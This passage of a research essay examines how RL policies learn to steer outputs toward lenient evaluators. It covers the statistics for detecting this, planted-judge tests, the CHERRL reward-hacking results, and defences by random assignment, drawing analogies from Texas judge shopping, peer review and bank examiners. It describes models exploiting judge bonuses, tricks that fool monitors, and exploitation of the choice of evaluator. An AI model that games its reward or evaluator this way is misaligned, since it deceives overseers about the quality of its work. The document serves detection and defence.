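Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of independent questions that a comparison needs. For the steering gain it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

where δ is the smallest gain worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation of the per-output differences, r − Σₖ sₖrₖ. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size δ. If σ is 0.4, detecting a gain of 0.05 takes about 500 outputs. A gain of 0.10 takes about 125, and a gain of 0.02 about 3,100.

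In the two-judge example, σ would be about 0.32 if the judges' mistakes were independent, so 0.4 leaves some margin. Shadow scoring needs only about 310 outputs to detect a gain of 0.05 because it compares scores for the same output, which removes most of the variation in quality. Comparing the average rewards of two separate groups, one routed normally and one assigned at random, would take about 1,500 outputs in each group.

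Three common situations call for a larger sample:

- **Several outputs share a prompt.** Such outputs tend to score alike, so they carry less information than independent ones. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error about three times as large on one reading test. An increase of that size would require nine times as many outputs. Taking one output per prompt avoids the problem.
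- **The starting gain is also an estimate.** If the developer measures it on a sample of the same size, each sample needs about 1,000 outputs instead of 500. A large sample before training is a better use of money, since every later check can reuse it.
- **The developer checks repeatedly.** Twenty independent checks at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% by 20 fixes this, but raises the sample from 500 to about 950 per check.

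The cost is usually modest. At the price quoted earlier for GPT-5 as a judge, 500 extra verdicts would cost about a dollar.

The developer should test the measurement before relying on its result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) borrows a routine from laboratory science for measuring changes in a model's behaviour. The routine starts with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. For steering, the developer can split the starting model's outputs into two random halves and compare their gains.

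Kaplan also recommends reporting how large a change could be missed when a result is negative. With 500 outputs and a σ of 0.4, the 95% interval extends 0.035 either side of the estimate, so a measured change of zero is compatible with a real gain of up to 0.035. In Kaplan's tests, most of the noise came from variation in the model's answers, so asking more questions improved precision more than using a better judge would have.

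Averaging over all prompts can hide a gain that occurs on only a few of them. If steering adds 0.25 on a tenth of prompts, the overall gain is 0.025, which takes about 2,000 outputs to detect. A few dozen outputs from the affected prompts would be enough. Steering is likely to appear first on the hardest prompts, so the developer should sample those separately.

### Finding the style that changes the evaluator

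If the gain is rising, the next step is to find out which output features are responsible. The developer can list features that a program can measure, such as length, code blocks, equations, parsing errors and stock phrases, and fit a model that predicts the evaluator from them within each type of prompt. The developer should look for features that both predict the lenient evaluator and have become more common since training began. Both conditions matter because a predictive feature may have been present before training, and a feature may become more common because every evaluator rewards it.

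In the earlier example, a policy adds a short calculation to its advice on renting or buying a home. Suppose the router sends the more generous judge 70% of answers with a calculation and 20% of answers without one. If the share of answers with a calculation rises from 10% to 40%, the share sent to that judge rises by 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 percentage points. With a leniency gap of 0.25, this adds about 0.04 to the average score.

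A correlation like this could mislead, because answers with calculations may also be longer, and the router may be responding to length. The developer can check by deleting the calculation from stored answers and running the router again. If the generous judge's share drops, the calculation itself affects the routing. This experiment needs no new scores, so it can cover thousands of outputs.

If you test 40 irrelevant features at a 5% threshold, about two will look significant by chance. Holm's correction reduces the risk of these false positives by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies this correction across every comparison, including those an analyst doesn't report.

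### Planting a lenient judge

These measurements can detect steering only after it has begun. A planted-judge test checks in advance whether a training procedure would produce steering if a lenient evaluator were available, and whether the monitoring would detect it.

The developer picks a harmless marker that the policy already produces sometimes, such as a particular closing phrase, and adds an evaluator that passes almost everything. The router sends outputs with the marker to this evaluator and all others to the normal one. A program deletes the marker before either evaluator reads the output, so neither can reward the marker itself.

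A control run uses the same prompts and evaluators but chooses the evaluator at random, so the marker can't affect which one is chosen. The lenient evaluator should score the same share of outputs as it does at the start of the test run. If the marker becomes much more common in the test run than in the control, training has reinforced it for its effect on the routing. If it spreads equally in both, something else is responsible, such as the marker's tendency to appear in good answers.

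Someone who doesn't know the marker should then try to find it using the logs and shadow scores. The developer should run the test on a copy of the policy, then discard the copy because training may have taught it a useless habit.

### CHERRL and its results

The nearest existing method is CHERRL (2026), short for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL. Wang and colleagues built it because researchers studying an ordinary judge rarely know its biases, the true quality of the outputs or when a policy began to exploit those biases. CHERRL uses two judges. One scores the output against a list of criteria, and the other checks for one chosen feature and adds 0.5 to the score if the feature is present. Training uses the total, while the researchers record the two parts separately.

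They trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on two sets of tasks: VerInstruct, which tests instruction-following, and the medical questions of HealthBench. They did four runs on each set, adding a bonus for a different feature in each run: certain words, a friendly closing, self-praise or a fixed format. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and its total reward rose while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

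Wang and colleagues dated the onset by requiring both that the average bonus was large enough and that the feature appeared in enough of the top-scoring outputs. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and chose the training step that came up most often.

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
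| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures how the feature was associated with success in the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means that the feature was less common in successful outputs than in unsuccessful ones. On both sets of tasks, features with higher ratios took hold sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for good answers also reinforces a feature that tends to accompany them, which gives the policy more chances to discover the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, but the pattern is a good reason to check a planted marker's odds ratio before training.

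Exploiting the bonus damaged performance on the tasks. The starting model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a bonus raised this to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, some of the affected policies declined little, so the damage could have gone unnoticed on a broad benchmark.

CHERRL tests exploiting, because both judges examine every output and the policy can't choose between them. To test steering, the experiment would have to let the feature decide which judge gives the score. CHERRL's method for dating the onset of exploiting would then work for steering too, using the steering gain instead of the average bonus.

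Wang and colleagues also used the six runs to compare ways of detecting exploitation from only the prompts, outputs and total scores. A language-model agent that could choose which steps to inspect and run its own statistics detected exploitation in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that read three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps missed it in three runs, and giving it the scores didn't help.

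The successful searches compared early and late outputs to find a suspicious feature, measured how common it was at several points in between, and then examined the period when it was rising. An agent in a development run compared only the first and last checkpoints and dated the onset at step 631 instead of 116. A developer looking for a steering style can follow the same three steps, but should not skip the intermediate checkpoints.

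### How strong to make the test

Wang and colleagues suspect that two of the CHERRL runs showed no exploitation because the rewarded feature was too rare for the policy to discover in time. A planted test can fail for the same reason and give false reassurance.

Lyu and colleagues give a rough guide to the strength needed. In their main runs, with 256 outputs per step, no trick spread unless it began with at least 1.92 rewarded outputs per step. Suppose a marker starts in 3% of outputs, and the normal judge passes about 20% of answers, as their vulnerable judges did on hard problems. With a planted judge that passes everything, marked outputs get about six extra passes per step. With a more realistic leniency gap of 0.25, they get 1.92 extra passes, the lowest rate at which any trick spread. The comparison is inexact because their figure counts all rewarded outputs, not just the extra ones.

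A developer should therefore start with an exaggerated gap to confirm that the test works, then reduce the gap towards its real size. Lyu and colleagues ran a similar check with a judge engineered to accept any answer that wasn't in the usual box. The policy was exploiting this judge by step 150, after about 300 accepted samples.

The prompts need to be hard. On easy problems, no trick spread in any of the runs, even with as many as 9.4 rewarded outputs per step. Most of the other answers in an easy problem's group also pass, so an output that passes gets an advantage of only about 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems.

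Detecting a marker that appears in 2% of control outputs and 5% of test outputs takes about 590 outputs from each run. But runs with the same settings can turn out differently. When Lyu and colleagues ran one setting with two random seeds, a second trick displaced the first in one run but disappeared in the other. A single pair of runs could therefore easily mislead, and three or more pairs would be a much better test.

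### False alarms

A change in the mix of tasks can look like steering. Suppose the lenient judge scores 10% of programming answers and 40% of chat answers. If chat grows from a third of prompts to two-thirds, that judge's overall share rises from 20% to 30%, even though the policy answers each prompt as before. The mix can change without anyone planning it. Trainers such as the one used for *Olmo 3* drop groups in which every output scores the same, so the remaining prompts change as the policy masters the easier ones. Computing shares and gains within each type of prompt helps, and using a fixed set of test prompts removes the problem.

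Real improvement can also move outputs to another judge. A policy that learns to solve harder algebra may write correct answers in forms that a rule-based checker can't parse, so more of them go to a fallback judge, which accepts them. The fallback judge's share rises, and so does the steering gain, because the checker would have given those answers zero. The routing did raise the score, but the fallback judge was right to accept the answers.

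The developer can settle this by having people check a sample of the outputs that gained. In the two-judge example, all of the gain comes from wrong answers. If most of the gain comes from right answers, it is better to repair the strict evaluator than to discourage the style.

### What the measurements miss

If all the evaluators make the same mistake, their shadow scores agree and the steering gain is correctly measured as zero, but the policy may still be exploiting that mistake. Kaplan points out that a judge's constant biases cancel out when it scores a model before and after a change, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spot. Adding another judge helps only if its blind spots differ from those of the existing judges.

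*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a partial check that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the marking criteria in its prompt, and the developer compares the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the criteria. The two probabilities move closer as the policy absorbs the criteria. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the strong judges' scores, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. But the check relies on the same criteria, so it can't reveal faults that they leave out. To find those, someone has to read the answers without relying on the criteria.

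Steering may also have begun before logging started. The starting model could come from an earlier run with the same router, or its fine-tuning data could include outputs that such a router helped select. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment by Khalifa and co-authors in which fine-tuning data with about 1% cheating examples was enough for cheating to resurface during reinforcement learning.

In the two-judge example, a developer who started logging after the policy had learned to steer would take 60% as the lenient judge's normal share. The measured gain would be 0.05 instead of 0.10, with no upward trend to notice. To avoid this, the developer can run the oldest available version of the model through the router and use the resulting shares as the baseline.

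A habit can also stay hidden in the setting the developer checks. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice that was partly harmful. With reasoning switched on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan didn't study routers, but a steering style could likewise appear in only some settings, so the shadow sample should include every reasoning setting used in training.

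## Assigning evaluators at random, and what it did in the courts

A developer who finds a rising steering gain can remove its cause by choosing the evaluator at random, so that the output can't affect the choice. Nobody appears to have compared random assignment in training with a router that reads the output. But in July 2022, a federal court in Texas that had been letting plaintiffs pick a particular judge began assigning judges at random, and researchers measured how plaintiffs responded.

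### How a plaintiff could pick a judge

The Texas filings described earlier depended on a gap in the courts' usual random assignment. Each of the 94 federal trial courts, called district courts, sets its own rules for assigning cases. When a district has several divisions, the random draw usually includes only the judges in the division where the plaintiff filed. If that division has only one judge, the draw can only pick that judge. U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024), an announcement from the federal judiciary, acknowledges that a litigant could "pre-select that judge by filing in that division".

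A random draw is therefore no protection if the plaintiff can choose the pool. A training system could have the same flaw. Suppose a classifier reads an answer, labels it as mathematics or general advice, and then picks one of three judges for that subject at random. The answer can't affect which of the three it gets, but adding an equation could still move it from the general advice pool to the mathematics pool.

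### Patent suits in Waco

Alan Albright litigated intellectual-property cases for nearly two decades before becoming a judge of the Western District of Texas in September 2018. He lived in Austin but set up his chambers a hundred miles away in Waco, in a courthouse that had no district judge. Under the court's rules he then received every civil case filed there.

*Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* (Ganglmair, Helmers and Love, 2024) reports that in the year before Albright arrived, plaintiffs filed about three patent suits a quarter in Waco and 17 in the whole district. Over the next three years they filed about 140 a quarter in the district, and almost all went to Albright. In 2021, one in four American patent suits was filed in Waco. The city has few technology companies, but plaintiffs could file there against any company with a regular place of business in the district, which also includes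 Austin and San Antonio.

Albright had invited this work in interviews and speeches, and his procedures suited patent owners. His standard timetable aimed for a trial within about 18 months. A company accused of infringement can ask the patent office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board to reconsider whether the patent is valid. That review also takes about 18 months, and the board often turned down requests when a trial would come first. Lawyers believed that Albright rarely paused a case for such a review and was reluctant to reject patents under the *Alice* decision on abstract ideas. He was also known for refusing to transfer cases to other courts, and an appeals court overturned several of those refusals.

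In November 2021, two senators wrote to Chief Justice John Roberts about the concentration of patent cases, and Roberts called for a study. The district acted first when its chief judge, Orlando Garcia, ordered on 25 July 2022 that new patent cases filed in Waco be assigned at random to one of twelve judges across the district.

### What happened to filings

Ganglmair and colleagues counted patent suits each month in 79 districts from July 2017 to October 2023. They measured the change in West Texas after the order and subtracted the change in the other districts to account for nationwide changes. Filings in West Texas fell by about 71%, from 76 a month to 22. A second comparison, with a weighted mix of the next ten most popular districts, implies a fall of about 68%.

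Albright's share of new cases in Waco fell from 100% to a monthly average of 11%. In the study's whole sample of randomly assigned cases, however, he had 34 of 198, or 17%. An even draw among ten to twelve judges would have given him between 16 and 20 cases. Some cases in the sample may not have been assigned at random, because suits related to an earlier case still went straight to that case's judge.

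The 71% probably overstates the fall in total filings for a similar reason. The researchers excluded related cases filed after the order, but they did not classify earlier cases as related or unrelated, so the earlier count appears to include follow-on suits of a kind that the later count omits.

These figures come from a draft dated December 2024. The same conclusions appear in the abstract of the published version, *Randomly Albright* (Helmers, Ganglmair and Love, 2026, *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*). In the draft, Helmers and Love declare funding from the Computer and Communications Industry Association. Technology companies are often defendants in patent suits, so the funder had an interest in the result. But court filings are public, so another researcher could check the count.

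Most of the plaintiffs who had used Waco before the order stopped filing there. About 80% of the earlier suits came from non-practising entities, companies that enforce patents rather than make products. Their filings fell by about 72%. The patents that plaintiffs still took to Waco belonged to smaller international families, a sign of lower value. They had also gone through fewer rounds of continued examination at the patent office, which the researchers treat as a sign of strength. Several other measures of strength showed no clear difference. Still, the pattern suggests that the plaintiffs most likely to leave were those with valuable but weak patents, who had the most to gain from a lenient judge.

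### Why a draw reduces the reward for choosing

Ganglmair and colleagues explain the fall with a simple model. Suppose a losing plaintiff's patent is struck down with probability μ_L before Albright and a higher probability μ_H before any other judge. If a plaintiff who files in Waco gets Albright with probability ρ, the chance of losing the patent is the average over the judges:

ρμ_L + (1 − ρ)μ_H

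Filing in Waco rather than elsewhere lowers the chance by ρ(μ_H − μ_L). When ρ was 1, the plaintiff got the full difference between the judges. At a ρ of 0.1, the plaintiff gets only a tenth of it.

In the model's illustrative numbers, the plaintiff wins half the time and loses twice the value of the prize if the patent is invalidated. That happens to a quarter of losing plaintiffs before an ordinary judge and an eighth before Albright. Getting Albright for certain then raises the expected settlement by 6.25% of the prize, while a one-in-ten chance of getting him raises it by only about 0.6%. A slightly better prize in another court would outweigh that smaller gain.

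The model also shows why some suits might disappear instead of moving. Suppose the patent is worth three times the prize and going to trial costs a quarter of the prize. The plaintiff can expect to gain about 6% of the prize from a trial before Albright, but to lose about 11% under the random draw and slightly more in another court with the same prize. Since the threat of a trial is no longer credible, the defendant has no reason to settle and the plaintiff has no reason to sue.

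### Measuring the judge's own effect

Before the order, a difference between Albright's cases and other judges' cases could have come from the judge or from the kind of plaintiff he attracted. After it, a random draw decided which new cases he received, so the two causes could be told apart.

| | Albright | Other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from filing to scheduled trial | 718 days | 856 days |
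| Cases with a request to pause for patent-office review | 0 of 34 | 3 of 164 |
| Cases with a request to reject the patent under *Alice* | 0 of 34 | 4 of 164 |
| Finished cases that ended in settlement | 85% | 87% |

The timetable is the best-supported difference. After Ganglmair and colleagues adjusted for the month of filing, Albright's trial dates were 212 days earlier, although only 27 cases had a date. They also report that defendants before Albright made significantly fewer of the two kinds of request. This is weaker evidence, because even if defendants made these requests at the same rates before every judge, there would be about an even chance of seeing none in 34 cases.

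The dates are also only those the judges scheduled. Bloomberg Law's *Albright Leaves Hundreds of Cases for Busy Colleagues to Finish* (2026) reports that 129 of the district's civil cases had been pending for at least three years in September 2025, and that 70% of them were Albright's. Letting plaintiffs choose a popular judge had given them an advantage and also overloaded him.

A developer can also use random assignment to measure the leniency gap. If 10% of outputs go to evaluators at random, the difference between the evaluators' average scores on those outputs is an unbiased estimate of the gap. This method doesn't require a second verdict on any output, but it needs more outputs than shadow scoring to reach the same precision.

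### Related cases and other courts

The order didn't cover every patent case. If a plaintiff already had a case before Albright and sued another company over the same patent, the new suit usually went to him as well. Such a rule makes sense because a judge who has already studied a patent can handle the next dispute about it more quickly. But it also let plaintiffs with earlier cases before him avoid the random draw.

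*Judge Albright Still Gets Most West Texas Patent Cases*, by the patent-services company RPX, reports that filings rebounded after an initial drop and that Albright was still getting a disproportionate number. This is consistent with the 11% figure, which excludes related cases. His caseload later shrank, according to RPX's *West Texas Reforms Trimmed Judge Albright's Caseload in 2024*. That year the district also tightened the exemption by requiring plaintiffs to give "sufficient legal and factual justification" for treating a case as related, according to the advocacy blog Patent Progress (2024).

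It's less clear how many plaintiffs moved to other courts. Ganglmair and colleagues found no clear rise elsewhere in suits over the patents that had been asserted in Waco, and concluded that most of the missing litigation had stopped. But they cite earlier work by Helmers and Love, which estimated that about two-thirds of the cases Albright attracted would otherwise have gone to another district. If plaintiffs responded to the order in the same way, most of the missing suits moved. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026) supports that view. It reports that patent plaintiffs had moved to another Texas court and flooded it. Ganglmair and colleagues' data end in October 2023, so they could have missed a later shift.

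Albright announced in April 2026 that he expected to leave the bench at the end of August. By then, Bloomberg Law found little sign of patent plaintiffs returning to his district.

### A national policy that courts could decline

In March 2024, the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, addressed single-judge divisions more generally. It adopted a policy that suits seeking to block or enforce a law statewide or nationwide should go to a judge drawn from the entire district. It reasoned that having a local judge matters less when the ruling will affect people far beyond the local community.

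The Judicial Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* (2024) also tries to close a loophole. A plaintiff could file a narrow case in a single-judge division and then amend it to ask for a nationwide order. The guidance suggests that if the plaintiff does this within 30 days, or before significant steps in the case, the judge should send the case back for random assignment across the district.

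But the guidance is only advice, because federal law lets each court divide its own work. The ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'* quotes Randy Crane, chief judge of the Southern District of Texas, who found it helpful to learn that the policy "was not a mandate". In the Northern District of Texas, Chief Judge David Godbey wrote that its judges had discussed the matter on 27 March 2024 and agreed to change nothing.

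The policy seems to have had little effect so far. *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) gives the abstract of a study of lawsuits over immigration policy under Presidents Biden and Trump. Daniel and Alex Klerman found that liberal and conservative plaintiffs both chose favourable courts, but only conservative plaintiffs chose particular judges. From the limited evidence available, they conclude that neither the 2024 policy nor *Trump v. CASA*, the 2025 Supreme Court decision restricting nationwide injunctions, has curbed either practice.

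The argument continued through 2026. Law360's *FTC Gender Care Suit Sparks Latest Judge-Shopping Debate* describes concern over a federal agency suing a transgender health organisation in a conservative-friendly Texas district. A Republican senator introduced a bill against judge shopping, but court observers quoted in Law360's *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect* didn't expect it to make much difference.

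The Waco order applied to every new patent case filed there, while the national policy let the courts where judge shopping was happening decide whether to assign judges at random. A company with several training teams could repeat the national policy's mistake by recommending random assignment and letting each team decide whether to use it.

### Large bankruptcies

A company in financial trouble usually files its own bankruptcy case, so it chooses the court that will oversee its dealings with creditors. Ganglmair and colleagues cite studies by Eisenberg and LoPucki (1999) and Levitin (2023) that link the concentration of large bankruptcies in a few courts to judge shopping.

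For example, Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, had its headquarters in Connecticut but filed for bankruptcy in 2019 in White Plains, New York, where only one bankruptcy judge sat. The bankruptcy court for that district later began assigning its largest cases at random among its judges, wherever in the district the company filed.

The judiciary's committee studying patent cases found that similar problems might arise in bankruptcy cases. But it left bankruptcy out of its 2024 guidance, saying only that assignment in those cases "remains under study".

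### The case for local judges

The courts that kept single-judge divisions had practical reasons. 600 Camp's *Case Assignment back-and-forth* (2023) quotes a letter in which Godbey lists the convenience of jurors and witnesses, the burden of travel on court staff and communities' wish for local judges. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy argues that judges based in Dallas can't be expected to travel hundreds of miles for randomly assigned cases.

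In his 2023 letter on behalf of the Northern District of Texas, Godbey also wrote that the issues with single-judge divisions are old and "not limited to any one class of litigant". The complaint that critics are selective has some merit. Klerman and Klerman found that both sides choose favourable courts but only conservatives choose particular judges. If so, a rule against choosing judges mainly restrains conservatives.

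Critics of the divisions accept that local courts are valuable. Writing with the Brennan Center for Justice, Shanor (2023) calls them important for access to justice in less populous areas in *Submission of a Proposal to Adopt a Rule to Increase the Randomness*. The proposal would require courts to draw a judge at random only when a plaintiff wants an order that reaches beyond the district. Shanor points out that some big districts with several divisions, such as those covering western Missouri and northern New York, already draw from all their judges wherever a plaintiff files.

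Shanor also describes an advocacy group that incorporated in Amarillo, Texas, shortly after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. The group then sued there to challenge the approval of abortion medication, before a judge who had publicly criticised *Roe*. It had created its local connection to get that judge.

In training, the closest equivalent of a local judge is an evaluator with expertise in the subject. A developer can keep that expertise by using the prompt to determine the subject, then choosing at random among evaluators qualified in it. Because the subject is set before the policy responds, the policy can't change it to get a different group of evaluators.

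### How much randomness a training run needs

Replacing only a share of the router's decisions with random ones reduces the reward for steering by the same share. In the earlier two-judge example, the steering style raises a wrong answer's chance of passing by 0.25. If a random draw assigns a share q of outputs to judges, the style gives no advantage on those outputs, and its average advantage falls to 0.25 × (1 − q).

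The drift-penalty formula then gives the style's final share of wrong answers, starting from 20%:

| Share of outputs assigned at random | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 47% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 24% | 29% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 20% | 21% | 75% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With a fairly strong penalty, making half of the assignments random helps substantially. With the weak penalties that many developers use, even making 99% of them random is not enough, because an advantage of 0.0025 is still large compared with a β of 0.001. These results assume that training reaches its optimum. In a shorter run, partial randomness would also slow steering, because a smaller advantage takes longer to reinforce. A developer who uses little or no drift penalty should still make every assignment random, or choose the evaluator from the prompt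 alone.

Random assignment also adds noise. In the school example, one of four equally good essays might go to Brown by chance, and the update would then favour it even though it is no better than the others. This averages out over many groups, because the assignment doesn't depend on style, but it makes training less efficient. The developer can avoid most of the noise by randomly drawing one evaluator for each prompt to judge the whole group of outputs, so that the evaluator's severity cancels out.

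### Making the draw safely

The system should draw the evaluator after the policy has finished writing. If it draws earlier, the evaluator's identity could leak into the prompt, perhaps through the marking instructions. The policy couldn't change the evaluator, but could learn to recognise it and exploit its particular errors. In a conversation, the system should wait to draw until the policy has written the last reply that the evaluator will score.

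The draw also needs a seed that the output can't affect. The seed is the number from which a computer generates its random choices. Computing it from the text of the output makes the choice easy to reproduce, but it also means the same text always goes to the same evaluator. If "0.5" goes to the strict judge and "1/2" to the lenient one, the model can learn to write "1/2". The danger is greatest for short answers, because longer ones rarely repeat word for word.

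A safer seed combines a secret key with the prompt's identifier and the training step. The step is included because a prompt may appear several times in a run, and if its evaluator never changed, the policy could learn what that evaluator scores highly on that prompt. The system should store the seed so that the developer can later check that the system followed the draw. Making a new draw for every retry would allow retries until a favorable evaluator came up, much as a plaintiff might dismiss and refile a case until it reached a friendly judge.

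Exemptions from random assignment need as much care as the draw itself. Suppose a developer draws judges at random but always sends answers containing code to the lenient judge, because it can run programs. In the two-judge example, a wrong answer with code would pass 30% of the time, while one without code would go to a randomly drawn judge and pass 10% of the time on average. If 20% of wrong answers contain code at the start, that share would rise to 65% at β = 0.1. This is not much better than the 75% reached without any random assignment, even though the draw may still cover most outputs at the start.

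A similar exemption could arise by accident if the system reuses an old verdict when a new answer closely resembles one it has already scored. Like the related-case rule in Waco, this saves work, but a policy that once received a generous verdict could keep getting it by repeating itself. The system could prevent this by reusing a verdict only when the new draw picks the same evaluator.

Random assignment doesn't make the evaluators stricter. The average time from filing to the trial date Albright scheduled was 713 days before the order and 718 days after it. Likewise, the lenient judge in the example still passes 30% of wrong answers when the assignment is random. If the policy finds a trick that always fools the lenient judge and gives no advantage with the strict one, a wrong answer using the trick passes 24% of the time, compared with 10% for an ordinary wrong answer. Removing the reward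 for the trick requires a better judge or a smaller role for the lenient one.

### Capping the odds

A fully random draw discards the router's information about which evaluator suits which output. The change in Waco had a similar drawback, since it moved patent cases from Judge Albright, a specialist, to judges with less experience of them. IPWatchdog's *As Judge Albright Prepares to Leave the Bench* (2026) quotes a lawyer who praised him for never losing "the perspective of being in trial counsel's shoes".

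One compromise is to let the router favor some evaluators but cap the chance that any one of them is assigned. The Fair Courts Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2023, would have capped any federal judge's chance of receiving a given case at 25%. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows how to apply such a cap at academic conferences, where reviewers may try to get particular papers.

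Instead of picking the single assignment with the highest total similarity, as conference software usually does, Jecmen and colleagues choose a probability for each pairing and maximise the expected similarity,

Σ S_rp × P(reviewer r gets paper p), with each probability at most Q_rp

where S_rp measures how well the reviewer's expertise fits the paper and Q_rp is the cap. The usual limits on reviewers' workloads still apply. The method first finds the best set of probabilities, then draws a complete assignment that matches them. The organisers can use one cap for everyone or set a lower one for a suspicious pairing, such as a reviewer and an author who have worked together.

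The cap holds however someone manipulates the similarity scores. With a cap of 50%, a reviewer who has agreed to favour a paper gets it at most half the time. The tradeoff is that each paper needs more candidates. A paper that needs three reviewers must have at least six candidates, since each has at most a 50% chance of being assigned.

On data reconstructed from a 2018 machine-learning conference, a 50% cap kept 90.8% of the highest possible similarity. Similarity is the software's estimate of fit, so the quality of the reviews might fall by more or less than the loss of about 9% in similarity.

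Jecmen and colleagues also considered limiting the chance that two allied reviewers get the same paper. Finding the best assignment under arbitrary limits of this kind is computationally intractable, but it is manageable when the organisers only need to keep apart reviewers from the same institution. This matters for a training system that uses several judges per output, because judges built from the same model may share errors.

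For a router that picks one evaluator per output, the effect of a cap depends on the number of evaluators. With two judges and a 50% cap, each judge is chosen half the time, so steering gains nothing. With two judges and a 75% cap, an output can raise the lenient judge's chance only from 25% to 75%, which is half the advantage it would have without a cap. With many judges and a 50% cap, an output could raise one lenient judge's chance from zero to 50%. This also leaves half the advantage, which the table above shows is too much when the drift penalty is weak.

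The accuracy lost to random assignment depends on how much better the router's choice is than the alternatives. Based on Wu and Lu's results, replacing their network's choice with the best single reward model for a random half of the pairs would lower accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points on familiar material, but by only 0.1 on the unfamiliar benchmark.

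## Closing the other ways out: repeat attempts, unscored outputs and chosen auditors

Random assignment doesn't make a lenient evaluator stricter. It also offers little protection if rejected outputs can be resubmitted, if outputs can bypass scoring, or if evaluators get more work by being generous. Banks, factories and borrowers have found all of these ways around their examiners, and researchers have measured some of the results.

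### Two examiners for the same bank

An American bank operates under a charter, or licence, from either the federal government or a state. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with a federal, or national, charter. A state bank has both a state regulator and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). All these regulators rate banks on the same scale, CAMELS, which runs from 1 (best) to 5 and covers six subjects, including capital, earnings and management. A bad rating can raise a bank's insurance premiums and block its mergers.

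Because banks choose their charters, simply comparing regulators' ratings would not separate lenient examiners from healthy banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) instead compares the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same bank between 1996 and 2010. A rule makes this possible by having the two kinds of examiner take turns at many state banks, switching every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks, whatever the bank's condition.

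Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal decisions. On average, switching from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the standard deviation of that bank's ratings over time. The gap was widest for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

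The gap alone doesn't show which examiner was right. But banks that federal examiners had rated much more harshly than state examiners were more likely to get into serious trouble later, defined as a rating of 4 or 5. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap raised the likelihood by 40%. Those ratings are themselves examiners' opinions, but states with larger gaps also had more bank failures, which is more independent evidence. The researchers caution that neither pattern proves that leniency caused the trouble. In their draft abstract, they wrote that inconsistent regulation "adversely impacts" its effectiveness, but in the published version (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) they wrote only that it may.

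State examiners were especially lenient when local unemployment was high, presumably because a tough rating could lead to local job losses. The gap was smaller in states that spent more of their budget on training examiners. The researchers found no sign that corruption explained it.

Having state and federal bank examiners take turns had two drawbacks that matter for training. Both had previously examined each bank in every period, so alternating saved work but halved the strict examiner's presence. After the change, ratings also became more lenient than those of similar banks outside the scheme.

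Banks could also predict the turns, and their reported profits, expenses and bad loans began to change in the two quarters before a federal examination. The researchers call this window-dressing. A training system that alternated judges by step number would have a similar weakness if anything in the prompt revealed which judge would score the output.

### Limits on changing regulator

A bank that dislikes its examiner can also switch charters. Colonial Bank, which failed in 2009, moved from a state to a national charter in 2003 and back in 2008, when its national regulator, the OCC, was preparing to downgrade it.

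Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, describes this case and measures the wider pattern. Among national banks rated 3, about a third of those that kept their charter got a better rating at the next examination, compared with two-thirds of those that switched. For state banks, the figures were about a third of those that kept their charter and about half of those that switched.

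Regulators are supposed to turn away unsafe applicants, so the banks that switched may have been healthier. To separate the two explanations, Rezende used differences in the fees that each regulator would charge a bank of a given size, which give a bank a reason to switch unrelated to its health. Switching still improved ratings considerably. Banks that had switched also failed more often than other banks with the same rating, which suggests that their new ratings were too generous.

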